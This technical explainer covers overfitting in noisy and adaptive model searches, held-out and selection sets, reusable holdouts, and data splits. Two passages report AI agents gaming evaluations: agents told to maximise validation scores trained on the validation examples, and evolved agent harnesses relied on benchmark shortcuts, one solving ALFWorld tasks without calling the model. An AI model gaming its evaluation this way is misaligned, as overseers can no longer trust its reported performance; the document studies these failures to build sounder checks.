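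Earlier theorists assumed that the search re-scores the parent at every step and replaces the old score with the new one. For a string of n bits, such a search finds the best string in a reasonable time only if noise affects no more than about log(n)/n² of the scorings. Antipov and Doerr proved that a search that always keeps the parent's first score can do so even when noise affects a constant fraction of the scorings.

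In another test, on strings of 512 bits with noise in about one scoring in 500, the version that kept the first score found the best string every time. The version that re-scored never found it within the time limit, and its best strings averaged only 59% of the maximum score.

Their explanation is that if the parent's score is too low, a worse candidate can easily replace it, and near the best solution most new candidates are worse. If the parent's score is too high, the search only has to find a candidate that is truly as good as that score, and there is usually one close by.

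The second part may not hold for machine learning. In the example with three candidates, A's 88% was higher than the true accuracy of any candidate, so the search might never find one whose true accuracy was above 88%. The proof also covers only one algorithm and scoring rule, although Antipov and Doerr expect similar results elsewhere.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports a similar effect in searches where language models rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model proposes four new versions, and the search keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a small set of questions. In most experiments the questions stayed the same across generations, so lucky scores built up. Adjusted for how easy each set was for the starting instruction, the survivor's score after 11 to 20 generations was about 14 points too high with 16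 questions, 7 with 64, and 2 with 256.

One small experiment tested the survivor and its challengers on 64 new questions in each generation. Over three runs, the search made 33 replacements, compared with 16 when the questions stayed the same. With new questions, 39% of the replacements made the instructions worse, compared with 25% with fixed questions. The final gain in true accuracy was 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 with fixed ones. The difference in the share of harmful replacements could be chance, and the runs with new questions also had fewer usable proposals per generation.

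Most proposed changes were harmful. After the first generation, only 4–39% of new versions were better than the ones they would replace, depending on the model and task. A survivor with an inflated score is hard to beat, which blocks many bad changes along with some good ones. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Switching to new questions removes that protection, so every bad proposal gets another chance to win by luck.

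Both of these searches keep a single survivor and discard its old scores. The version of TPOT that re-scores survivors keeps more than one and retains their old scores, so it is probably less vulnerable. With a lifetime average, one bad score has little effect on a candidate that already has ten good ones. Larger populations also help. In simulations, *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) found that heavy noise slowed small populations by several orders of magnitude, but that the slowdown shrank rapidly as the population grew.

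A search can also re-score only the candidates close to the cut-off for survival, since those far above or below it don't need another scoring. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (2026) adjusts the number of scorings to rank the surviving elite correctly. On one noisy test problem, the algorithm kept about 60–80% of its elite from one generation to the next. Eventually the remaining candidates became so similar that it could no longer reliably tell which was better.

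## What does a separate held-out set protect against, and what does it cost?

Detecting a candidate that happens to suit the search's whole pool of data requires examples the search has never used. These can form a selection set, for choosing the final candidate from a few finalists, and a test set, for measuring how good that candidate is. Using one set for both would bias that measurement.

### Choosing the winner and reporting its quality

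Suppose a search has scored 1,000 review classifiers on a validation set and kept the top three (A, B and C) as finalists. A selection set and a test set each contain 500 unused reviews.

| Candidate | True accuracy | Validation score | Selection score | Test score, if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 90% | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| B | 87% | 89% | 88.4% | 86.4% |
| C | 86% | 88% | 85.6% | 86.2% |
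| D | 88% | 86% | not a finalist | |

The outcome depends on which sets the researcher uses:

1. With neither set, the researcher picks A and reports 90%, which is 6 points too high.
2. With only the test set, the researcher still picks A but reports 84.6%. The report is now about right, but A is the worst of the three finalists.
3. With only the selection set, the researcher picks B and reports 88.4%. The choice is better, but the score is 1.4 points too high.
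4. With both sets, the researcher picks B and reports 86.4%. This estimate has no bias from selection, although its standard error is still about 1.5 points.

Neither set helps with D, the best candidate of all, because the search had already dropped it.

The selection set also has a winner's bias, which grows with the number of finalists. If the finalists are equally good and make independent errors, the best of three scores about 1.4 points too high on 500 reviews, and the best of 20 about 3 points too high. The bias for 1,000 candidates was 5.2 points, so a selection set is most useful when there are few finalists.

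### What a selection set costs in data

Lévesque found that holding out a selection set worsened the final model. This is probably because taking examples from the training set makes every candidate weaker, while taking them from the validation set makes every score noisier. Retraining the winner on all the data lets the final model learn from the held-out examples, but the search still had to choose candidates without them.

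A small calculation shows the cost. Suppose a random search tries 100 candidates whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point. There are 500 held-out reviews, and on all 500 together each candidate's luck has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. These are the expected results:

| Use of the 500 reviews | Chosen candidate's true accuracy, compared with the average candidate |
|---|---|
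| All 500 for validation | 1.96 points better |
| 250 for validation, 250 to choose among the best ten | about 1.85 points better |
| 250 for validation, 250 unused | 1.66 points better |

A selection set recovers most, but not all, of what is lost by using a smaller validation set. If the candidates don't depend on earlier scores, the best way to use two sets of scores is to average them, which a single large validation set does automatically. Making the final choice on the selection set alone discards the scores from the first 250 reviews. Under these assumptions, a selection set can only make a random search worse.

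The trade-off changes when the search learns from its validation scores. In Schröder and colleagues' Bayesian searches on the Adult dataset, these scores were inflated by about 0.8 points more for late proposals than for early ones. An early candidate that is truly half a point better than a late one would usually lose to it. Averaging more scores from the same validation set can't remove this bias, but comparing the candidates on a separate selection set does.

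The loss of data therefore outweighs the protection when the search is random or short, or when the models would still improve noticeably with a few hundred more examples. A selection set makes more sense for a long adaptive search on a dataset large enough to spare the examples. Adaptive overfitting is worst on small datasets, but those are also where the models most need every example for training, so repeated cross-validation is probably a better use of the data.

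### Nested cross-validation

A small dataset may also be too small for a separate test set. Nested cross-validation uses every example for testing once, at the price of running the whole search several times. With 1,000 reviews, five outer folds and five inner folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the 1,000 reviews into five outer folds of 200.
2. Set one outer fold aside and run the complete search on the other 800. Score each candidate by five-fold cross-validation within those 800.
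3. Retrain the winner on all 800 reviews.
4. Score it once on the 200 reviews set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other four outer folds, starting the search from scratch each time.
6. Average the five outer scores. This is the performance estimate.
7. Run the search once more on all 1,000 reviews to get the model for actual use.

With K outer folds, k inner folds and T candidates, each search takes kT + 1 model fits, counting the retraining of the winner. The total is

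(K + 1) · (kT + 1)

| Candidates per search | One search with 5-fold cross-validation | Nested, with 5 outer folds and the final search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 501 fits | 3,006 fits |
| 10,000 | 50,001 fits | 300,006 fits |

The result estimates the performance of the search procedure, not any one model. The five searches may well return five different models, which is a sign that the search is unstable but doesn't invalidate the average. Deploying whichever of the five had the best outer score would be a mistake, because it would turn the outer folds into a selection set. The estimate is slightly pessimistic because each search had 800 reviews and the final one has 1,000.

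Nested cross-validation uses outer folds to measure how good the winning candidate is. It doesn't improve the choice of candidate, because each search overfits its inner folds as much as it would without the outer folds. If there is plenty of data, a single test set can measure the winner's quality without the extra searches.

### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set protects against overfitting only as long as its results don't influence the search. Suppose a team runs a search every week, checks the winner on the same test set, and adjusts the search if the score is disappointing. After 50 weeks, it has made 50 adaptive queries to the test set.

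One can limit the damage by counting how many different things the team could have learned. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a result that goes back to Dwork and colleagues. Suppose the answers from the held-out set can form only M different sequences. Given the training data and the random seeds, there are then at most M candidates that the search could end with, and the earlier guarantee for non-adaptive queries applies to them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of every one of them on n held-out examples is within

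√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value. For 5,000 held-out examples, 50 submissions and 95% confidence, the formula gives these limits:

| What the search learns after each submission | Possible sequences | Largest error in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.9 points |
| Whether it set a new record, with at most seven records allowed | 14 million for the seventh record | 4.7 points |
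| Whether it set a new record, with no limit on records | 2⁴⁹ | 6.1 points |
| Its exact accuracy | 5,001⁵⁰ | 21 points |

(The first row assumes a winner fixed in advance, and the second divides the 5% error probability among the seven records.) These are worst cases, but they show why giving less precise answers helps. Two methods from 2015 do this in different ways.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, needs an open dataset, which the analyst can use freely, and a hidden one. For each candidate it does the following:

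1. It computes the candidate's accuracy on both datasets.
2. If the two accuracies differ by less than a threshold, give or take some random noise, it returns the accuracy on the open data.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the accuracy on the hidden data with a little noise added, and deducts one from a budget B.
4. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of 2 points, a candidate that scores 86% on the open data and 85.5% on the hidden data gets the answer 86%, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden examples. A candidate that scores 90% on the open data and 85% on the hidden data has overfitted the open data, and it gets an answer such as 85.3%. Only this second kind of answer uses up the budget.

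With high probability, all the answers are within τ of the truth if the hidden set has on the order of √B · ln(m) / τ² examples, where m is the number of queries and B is the number of overfitted candidates allowed. (This leaves out a constant and a smaller logarithmic factor.) The required size grows only logarithmically with the number of queries, and allowing four times as many overfitted candidates only doubles it.

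The method has severe practical limits, though. For 1,000 queries, a budget of 20 and answers accurate to within 3 points, the formula gives about 34,000 examples, and that still has to be multiplied by a large constant. If the models are flexible, the open data also can't be the set they trained on, because a model that has memorised its training examples scores 100% on them and every query would use up some of the budget. A search would therefore need a training set, a validation set to serve as the open data, and a held-out set, in addition to a test set.

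Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It tracks the lowest error published so far, R, and uses a step size η. If a new submission's held-out error is lower than R by more than η, the Ladder rounds that error to a multiple of η and publishes it as the new R. Otherwise it publishes the old R again.

The Ladder's guarantee follows from the same counting argument. The published error can fall only about 1/η times, since each fall is at least roughly η. For k submissions, the logarithm of the number of possible sequences of published scores is therefore about (1/η) · ln(k/η), and the error from overfitting is about √( ln(k/η) / (ηn) ). A larger η reduces this error but makes the published score coarser. The overfitting error and η are about equal when η is about (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), and the published score is then within a constant times that amount of the true error of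 the best submission so far.

This allows an enormous number of submissions, but the cube root makes the guarantee weak. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions it comes to about 16 points, before the constant. Halving it takes about eight times as many labels, where an ordinary standard error would need four times as many. (Blum and Hardt also gave a version that needs no step size. It requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.)

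The Ladder also gives an automated search no information about submissions that don't set a record. Without scores for these submissions, a Bayesian search couldn't fit its surrogate model, and an evolutionary search couldn't rank its population. The search would also miss candidates that improve on the best score so far by less than the step.

Such limited feedback may hinder language models less. Bertran and colleagues used a stricter Ladder that returns only a yes or no for whether a model has set a record. They tested it with research agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, which wrote and trained models for eight tasks, including income prediction, image classification and language modelling. On untouched data for all eight tasks, agents given only the yes or no did as well as or slightly better than agents given exact scores. The researchers suggest that the agents mostly choose between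 approaches that differ widely in performance, so a yes or no is enough to tell them apart.

On the five classification tasks, with at most 50 submissions and seven records, a tighter version of the formula guaranteed that the error was at most 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the task and the record. The observed gaps between validation and untouched data were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

The same study includes a check for overfitting that takes extra computing but no extra data. One agent searches with access to validation scores, and another summarises its best strategy in a very short prompt. A third agent sees only that prompt and the training data, and tries to reproduce the result. The prompt has room for a good general strategy but not for the quirks of thousands of validation examples. With prompts of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the third agent came within 5% of the original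 validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 stages of the searches.

The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 stages, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. The third agent, now with a 128-token prompt, failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, and also failed on 6 of the other 64. The agents with validation access overfitted blatantly, often by training on the validation examples, so the check may be less reliable at detecting the slow overfitting of an ordinary search.

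### Searches led by language models

Several recent searches evolve a harness, the prompts, tools and control code around a language model, without changing the model itself. A candidate is one version of the harness, and the search scores it on tasks such as fixing software bugs. Many studies of harness search report results on the same tasks that the search used.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested harness evolution with separate tasks for the search and the final evaluation. They split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the final harness and 34 for testing. The average success rate of three models on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% with either the original or the evolved harness. When the search and the final evaluation used the same 89 tasks, evolution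 raised the success rate on a single attempt from 67.6% to 69.7%.

The researchers conclude that the search overfitted severely. That may be right, but the experiment is better evidence that the evolved harnesses improved performance very little than that the gain disappeared on new tasks. The gain was only 2.1 points, less than the 2.9 points that one task out of 34 is worth. Ten tasks are also very few for choosing a winner, since a single lucky success adds 10 points.

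Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can also miss shortcuts that work only on that benchmark. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts in the evolved code and measured how far the score fell when they disabled them. In the 21 settings where evolution had significantly raised the score on the search tasks, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average. This is a broader kind of overfitting than a chance match with a validation set.

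The clearest case was ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores, where a harness evolved for a very small model solved every search task without calling the model. The harness contained a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. Held-out ALFWorld tasks use similar objects and wording, so such a harness can do well on them too. Of the six harnesses evolved for this benchmark, only one did worse on held-out tasks than the harness it started from.

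The opposite happened in two settings on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs. Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts in the code, but both harnesses did worse than the originals on held-out tasks. Held-out tasks and code inspection therefore catch different problems.

In *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a language model improves both another model's harness and its own. The study uses three separate sets of bug-fixing tasks: 110 for the search, 50 for validation and 108 for testing. After each round, the model making the changes sees the validation accuracy and which validation tasks its last change fixed or broke, but never the tasks themselves. The system also uses validation accuracy to choose the final harness, so that accuracy may be too high.

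They bound the average size of this bias with the same counting argument. If the feedback over all T rounds can take F different values and there are m validation tasks, the expected bias is at most

√( (ln F + ln(T + 1)) / (2m) )

With 50 validation tasks and six rounds, the bound is 14 points if the search gets no feedback, 25 points if it learns only whether each round was an improvement, and 51 points if it learns its accuracy each round. If it gets a full list of which tasks changed, the bound exceeds 100 points and is useless. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is informative only when the search gets little feedback compared with the number of validation tasks.

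Reused validation scores were still a useful guide for choosing between harnesses after six rounds, even though half of the changes in validation results did not recur when the researchers ran the same tasks again. In 4 of the 18 runs, the harness with the best validation accuracy was also the one from the last round. In the other 14, it did better on the test set than the last one nine times, tied twice and did worse three times. It led by at most 6.8 points and trailed by at most about 1.5.

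A search for faster constraint models gives a cleaner test of a selection set. A constraint model describes a problem such as a timetable as a set of variables and rules, and a solver program then looks for a solution. The way the model is written can greatly affect how long this takes. In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency*, Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the models for eight problems, with 100 attempts per run. For each problem, the search timed its candidates on eight instances. At the end, the original model and every candidate that had held the lead ran on a selection set of eight new instances, and the fastest became the winner. Another 16 instances formed the test set.

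For all ten search strategies in the study, choosing on the new instances gave a higher average speedup on the test set than taking the last leader. This selection kept the original model in 67 of the 240 runs. It chose a rewrite in the other 173, but 29 of those rewrites were no faster than the original on the test set, so about one in six of these choices was still a mistake.

Some of the benefit comes from the option to fall back on the original model, which protects against rewrites that only suit the search instances. The comparison also leaves out the drawback that Lévesque measured, because both ways of choosing used the same search on eight instances. A search on all 16 might have found better rewrites.

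Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, tested whether using one validation set for two purposes does harm. Their method searches for a short equation that fits a dataset. A language model proposes terms, and the method uses the validation data to decide which terms to keep and which equations to develop further. The researchers split the validation data into separate parts, one for each decision, and compared the results over ten runs on two datasets.

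| Dataset | Test error, one shared set | Test error, two separate sets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated lung cancer treatment | 0.0142 | 0.0159 | 0.68 |
| RNA polymerase measurements | 0.0113 | 0.0115 | 0.40 |

Separating the two decisions didn't help, and Saveliev and colleagues conclude that the search doesn't overfit to any meaningful extent. The evidence is convincing for the RNA data, where the confidence interval for the difference is about ±6% of the error. For the lung cancer data the interval is more than ±60%, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. The search also kept reusing both parts, and each was smaller than the original set, which could cancel out a small benefit. An equation with six terms, chosen in about 30 steps, also has little room to overfit.

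### When validation uses up the budget

Scoring candidates on held-out data can also take a lot of computing, even when there are plenty of labelled examples. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) compared searches that evolve AI agents under a fixed limit of 1,500 evaluations, where one evaluation is one agent attempting one example. GEPA, an existing tool, scores promising candidates on a whole validation set. With 200 validation examples, it had enough evaluations for only about seven candidates, and with 100, about 13.

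Halving the validation set improved the test results in all eight comparisons, which covered four benchmarks and two tools. On the three benchmarks scored by accuracy, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 9.1 points. If validation set size made no difference, all eight results would improve by chance once in 256 times.

Borthwick and colleagues argue that the best size for a validation set therefore tends towards zero when the budget is tight. Their own system, RoboPhD, has no validation set. In each round, three agents attempt the same 20 randomly drawn training examples, and the system updates their Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. At the end it returns the agent with the highest rating. RoboPhD beat both other tools on three of the four benchmarks. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 65.8%, against 58.5% and 54.2%.

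Going from 100 examples to zero is an extrapolation, however, and RoboPhD differs from the other tools in several ways. For example, the language model can test and revise each new agent before the agent competes. Without this feature, RoboPhD's accuracy on a benchmark of financial questions fell from 50.4% to 41.2%, below one rival's 48.2%. It would still have come first on the other two benchmarks it won.

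Although RoboPhD has no validation set, nearly every round scored the agents on examples that had not yet influenced the search, much as a new validation set would. This was possible because its 21 or so rounds drew about 420 examples in total, and three of the four benchmarks had at least 2,000 to draw from. A search that has only a few hundred examples would soon run out of new ones.

Without a separate selection set, the final choice is unreliable. In a simulation with three agents whose true accuracies were 70%, 69% and 68%, the best agent had the highest rating only 47% of the time after 30 rounds of 20 examples, compared with 33% for a random pick. A selection set might not do better. Scoring these three agents on 100 new examples would take 300 of the 1,500 evaluations and would find the best one only about 42% of the time. When finalists are this close, a wrong choice lowers accuracy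 by only a point or two, and the evaluations may be better used to find new candidates.

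## Why compare the finalists on one deterministic split?

When a search ends, only a few candidates are left, so each can have far more computing time than before. Nader and Azar (2021), in *Evolution of Activation Functions*, also changed the data at this point, from random validation splits during an evolutionary search to a single deterministic split for comparing the finalists.

### An evolutionary search that switches splits

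Each neuron in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Nader and Azar evolved alternatives. Each candidate paired a formula, built from operations such as sine and absolute value, with one of 11 methods for setting the network's random initial weights.

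The search ran for 50 generations with 100 candidates in each, and carried the best four over unchanged each time. For each candidate it trained a network for up to 50 epochs (passes through the training data), stopping early if the validation score went ten epochs without improving. The validation set was a random 10% of the training data, because reusing one fixed set might favour functions that happened to suit it.

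After the search, the worry was that a finalist might win because it "got lucky" and drew an easier validation set. Nader and Azar therefore fixed the split and followed this procedure:

1. Train the final candidates for 100 epochs, keeping each network's weights from the epoch with the best validation score.
2. Take the ten candidates with the highest fitness and remove duplicates.
3. Train each remaining candidate 30 times on identical training, validation and test data, so that only random factors such as the initial weights vary.
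4. Pick the three that do best on the validation set.
5. Compare their average test results with those of ReLU and two common variants of it, ELU and SELU, which also get 30 runs each.

They did this on ten datasets, using samples of 5,000 images for the three image tasks. The table gives the best average test result among the evolved functions and among the three standard ones.

| Dataset | Validation examples (approx.) | Best evolved | Best standard |
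|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 3,400 | 78.8% | 78.3% |
| Magic Telescope | 1,430 | 84.1% | 81.3% |
| EEG Eye State | 1,120 | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Robot Navigation | 410 | 92.1% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 sample | 375 | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST sample | 375 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| MNIST sample | 375 | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| Red Wine (squared error) | 120 | 0.485 | 0.746 |
| White Wine (squared error) | 370 | 0.578 | 0.753 |
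| California Housing (squared error) | 1,550 | 0.399 | 0.416 |

The evolved functions beat the standard ones every time, although the lead over ReLU on Fashion-MNIST was not statistically significant. Part of the gain may come from the initial weights, since the search could choose among 11 methods for setting them and each standard function had only one. On Robot Navigation, the search returned ReLU with different initial weights, so none of the gain came from the function.

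### What a shared split cancels

The final comparison can overfit only a little, because it involves at most ten candidates and the search doesn't generate new candidates from the winner. If ten finalists are equally good and their scores on a split vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as assumed earlier, the top scorer will look about 1.2 points better than it is. Among the roughly 5,000 candidates of the whole search, the top scorer would look about 2.9 points better than it is.

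A shared split also cancels the effect of split difficulty, but not luck specific to that split. Averaging over 30 runs doesn't remove that luck either, because all the runs use the same examples. In the MNIST result, the test set had 1,250 images, so the lead of 0.8 points amounts to ten images. Averaging over 30 runs reduces the standard error from training randomness to about 0.12 points, which makes the lead highly significant. But this only means that the lead would probably survive retraining on the same data. Another 1,250 images could give a noticeably different lead.

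In the earlier example of review classifiers, suppose one finalist is truly a point better than another, the pool holds 3,000 reviews, and each validation set has 600. Suppose also that training randomness has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about what Nader and Azar saw on MNIST.

| Training runs per finalist | Noise in the comparison | Better finalist wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on its own random split | 1.90 points | 70% |
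| 1 on a shared split | 1.33 | 77% |
| 30 on a shared split | 1.14 | 81% |
| 6 on each of five shared random splits | 0.69 | 93% |
| 6 on each of five shared folds | 0.52 | 97% |

Sharing the split clearly helps. Going from one run to 30 on that split adds only four percentage points, and spreading the 30 runs over five splits adds another twelve.

The procedure has two other weaknesses. The first is that it uses the same validation set to rank the finalists and to choose which epoch's weights to keep, so each run reports the best of 100 validation scores. A function whose score varies more between epochs will reach a higher maximum than an equally good but steadier one, and averaging over 30 runs doesn't remove this advantage. Training for a fixed number of epochs would avoid the problem, as would using a separate set of examples to decide when to stop.

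The final validation examples had also been used in the search, and only the test set was untouched. The random splits came from the same training data, so each validation example had already helped to score about a tenth of the candidates.

Nader and Azar did not run a search with a fixed validation set or a final comparison on random splits, so their results can't show whether switching from random splits to a fixed one helped. They also don't say whether they rescored the four survivors in each generation. Without rescoring, a survivor can keep a lucky score. Their argument for comparing the finalists on shared data is sound, but it doesn't require using a single split.

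### Training seeds and data splits

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so the same seed gives the same result. Researchers often repeat an experiment with several seeds and report the spread of the results. If the seeds change only the training, the spread doesn't include variation from the choice of data split.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured sources of variation on five tasks, including image classification and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. Drawing new data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights or the order of the training examples generally caused less than half as much.

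They also explain why more runs soon stop helping. If V is the variance of one run's score and ρ is the correlation between runs, the average of k runs has a variance of

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · V

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred runs are worth slightly less than two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied only the initial weights. Even on the task where this worked best, the runs were never worth more than about two full repetitions of the experiment, each with a new hyperparameter search. Varying the data splits was worth between two and ten repetitions.

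More recently, *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) also found that results varied more between splits than between seeds. It tested a model on five datasets of linked items, with ten splits and three seeds. The standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.50 points between seeds on a fixed split, and 0.56 to 1.00 points between splits.

When there is little data, results can vary much more between splits than between runs on the same split. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) used three seeds, each of which was supposed to hold out a different fifth of 5 to 10 planning problems. Two seeds happened to hold out the same problems, and their results differed by 1.5 points. The third held out different problems, and its result differed by 11 points. Treating the three seeds as three different splits would therefore underestimate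 the variation between splits.

Training randomness can still reverse a close ranking. *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026) compared two ways of representing smells as model input, using five seeds on the same five splits. Which one scored higher changed from seed to seed, and the average scores were practically equal.

*Switchcraft* (2026), a study of a program that decides which AI model should handle a request, varies the split and the training together. Each seed sets both the initial weights and the division into training, validation and test data, so the reported spread of 0.46 points covers both. The study then chooses which seed to report by validation accuracy. Because each seed has its own validation set, this partly favors seeds with easy splits. Nader and Azar fixed their split to avoid this problem.

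### The dispute over standard splits

Researchers in language processing had a similar argument about test data. For many tasks, everyone trained and tested on one "standard split" so that published results were comparable. Gorman and Bedrick (2019) questioned this practice in *We need to talk about standard splits*, using six published programs that label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. They first repeated the usual comparison on *Wall Street Journal* articles, where each program was significantly more accurate than its predecessor. They then repeated it on 20 random splits, and did the same with a version of the articles that a single annotator had relabelled.

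| Comparison | Accuracy on the standard split | Significant gain, original labels | Significant gain, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT to Collins | 96.46% to 97.14% | 20 of 20 splits | 20 of 20 |
| Collins to LAPOS | 97.14% to 97.22% | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS to Stanford | 97.22% to 97.35% | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford to NLP4J | 97.35% to 97.42% | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J to Flair | 97.42% to 97.74% | 20 | 20 |

Gorman and Bedrick concluded that the Stanford program was overfitted to the standard split. They recommended testing new systems on many random splits, with a correction for running many tests. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the lead disappeared, since it was larger than two of the leads that survived.

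Another explanation is possible. The standard split tests on separate articles, while the random splits put sentences from the same article into both training and test data. In the standard split, for example, "asbestos" appears 15 times in one training article and once in the test set. The Stanford program was better than LAPOS on words missing from the training data (90.6% against 88.7%), and random splits have fewer such words. It may therefore have been better on new articles even though the random splits didn't show it.

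The first reply made a similar point about random splits. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared scores on random splits with scores on newly sampled text from similar sources, such as tweets from a later day. The random splits gave overly optimistic scores on all seven tasks and could also rank systems wrongly. On random splits, a word-labelling program did better with a component that considers neighbouring labels together, but on new text it did significantly better without that component. Søgaard and colleagues recommended using several independent test sets or, failing that, deliberately unrepresentative splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones.

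Szymański and Gorman (2020) extended the idea of random splits by using cross-validation on several datasets to estimate the probability that one model will beat another, or that the two are practically equal.

Bouthillier and colleagues argued for random splits in 2021, but because of noise rather than overfitting. They suggested running both systems on the same series of splits and accepting the new one only if it wins often enough, for example on 75% of them. In simulations, comparing single runs missed about 75% of meaningful improvements, while this rule missed about 30% and rarely accepted a false one.

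In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) also advise researchers to "split repeatedly". They measure the benefit as a sample gain, which is how many times larger a single test set would need to be to give an equally precise estimate. According to an older approximation, testing on 20% of the data at a time can never give a gain above five, but they measured gains of up to about 11 on real data after 20 splits. The noise table above relies on the same kind of approximation, so it may understate the benefit of extra splits. Their results mainly concern the precision of a single method's score estimate, but they add that more precise scores also make comparisons between methods more reliable.

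### Several deterministic splits

Søgaard and colleagues' objection applies when future data will differ from the existing data, and reshuffling the existing data cannot fully address it. If the data are representative, the finalists can be compared on splits that are both random and shared. For example, one can fix five seeds in advance, use each to make one split, and train every finalist on all five splits.

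These are invented scores for two finalists:

| | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Split 4 | Split 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.0% | 83.5% | 87.0% | 84.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| B | 84.5% | 83.0% | 87.5% | 83.0% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| A minus B | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.8 |

If split 3 had been the only one, B would have won. If A had been scored on split 2 and B on split 3, B would have led by 4 points. The differences in the last row vary much less than the scores, because subtracting removes the effect of each split's difficulty. As in cross-validation, the splits overlap, so the usual standard error would be too small.

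A few rules follow from this:

- The test set must stay out of all five splits. To make every split a fair test, one would have to repeat the whole search inside each one, as in nested cross-validation.
- Like re-scoring, the five splits can't expose a candidate that suits the search's whole pool of data, so a separate selection set may still be worthwhile.
- Each finalist should get the same training seeds where possible, and at least one run on every split. If there is computing time left over, more splits are usually a better use of it than more seeds.

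Once the choice is final, the winner can be retrained on the training and validation data together, which Bouthillier and colleagues describe as customary. This makes sense when more examples would still improve the model and no training decision depends on the validation set. Nader and Azar could not do this without changing their procedure, because they used the validation set to pick the best epoch. They would first have to fix the number of epochs, for example at the typical best epoch in the earlier runs. The retrained model is then scored once on the test set.

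### How recent searches handle their finalists

*ConflictGuide* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the final evaluation strictly separate from the search. A language model edits the code that trains a machine learning model, and the system keeps edits that lower the validation error. It may also keep very small improvements if they ease a conflict between two things the model should do well. Unlike Nader and Azar, Xu and colleagues use the same validation set and seeds throughout the search.

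They run the search three times for each of five kinds of model, take one winner from each run, and freeze its code before computing any held-out result. They discard the trained weights and any settings fitted during the search, so only the code moves on to the final evaluation. They then retrain the original model and the competing winners from scratch, with the same seeds or on the same public splits. Retraining removes any benefit from a lucky training run, but code that happens to suit the validation set keeps that advantage until it is tested on new data.

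The final training data depend on the model. An image classifier and an image compressor train for a fixed number of steps, so they can use all the training images. Validation data determine when to stop training GCNII, a model for networks of linked items, so Xu and colleagues keep its validation sets. They train it on ten public splits of each of seven datasets, and all the finalists use the same splits.

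On the Wisconsin dataset, which the search had not used, the GCNII winners from ConflictGuide beat those from an ordinary search by 4.3, 0.4 and 1.4 points of accuracy in the three rounds. Each version's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.6 to 6.5 points between splits. That spread is a poor measure of how consistent the leads were, because it includes differences in difficulty between splits, which cancel when both versions are compared on the same splits. The spread of the differences, as in the last row of the invented example, would be a better measure. The comparison for a model of fluid flow used three training seeds and one official test set, so it doesn't reduce the effect of luck specific to that split, as in Nader and Azar's 30 runs.

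*FunL2O* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar but simpler approach. It searches over programs that prepare inputs for models that solve optimization problems, chooses among 48 candidates on validation problems, and reports results only on separate test problems, averaged over three pairs of runs with matching seeds.

The search itself also varies from run to run, and this can matter as much as how the finalists are compared. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three methods in which a language model evolves programs, 40 times each on each of five tasks, with 200 steps per run. They call each run a seed, but it is an independent search. Published comparisons usually rest on one run, or at most three.

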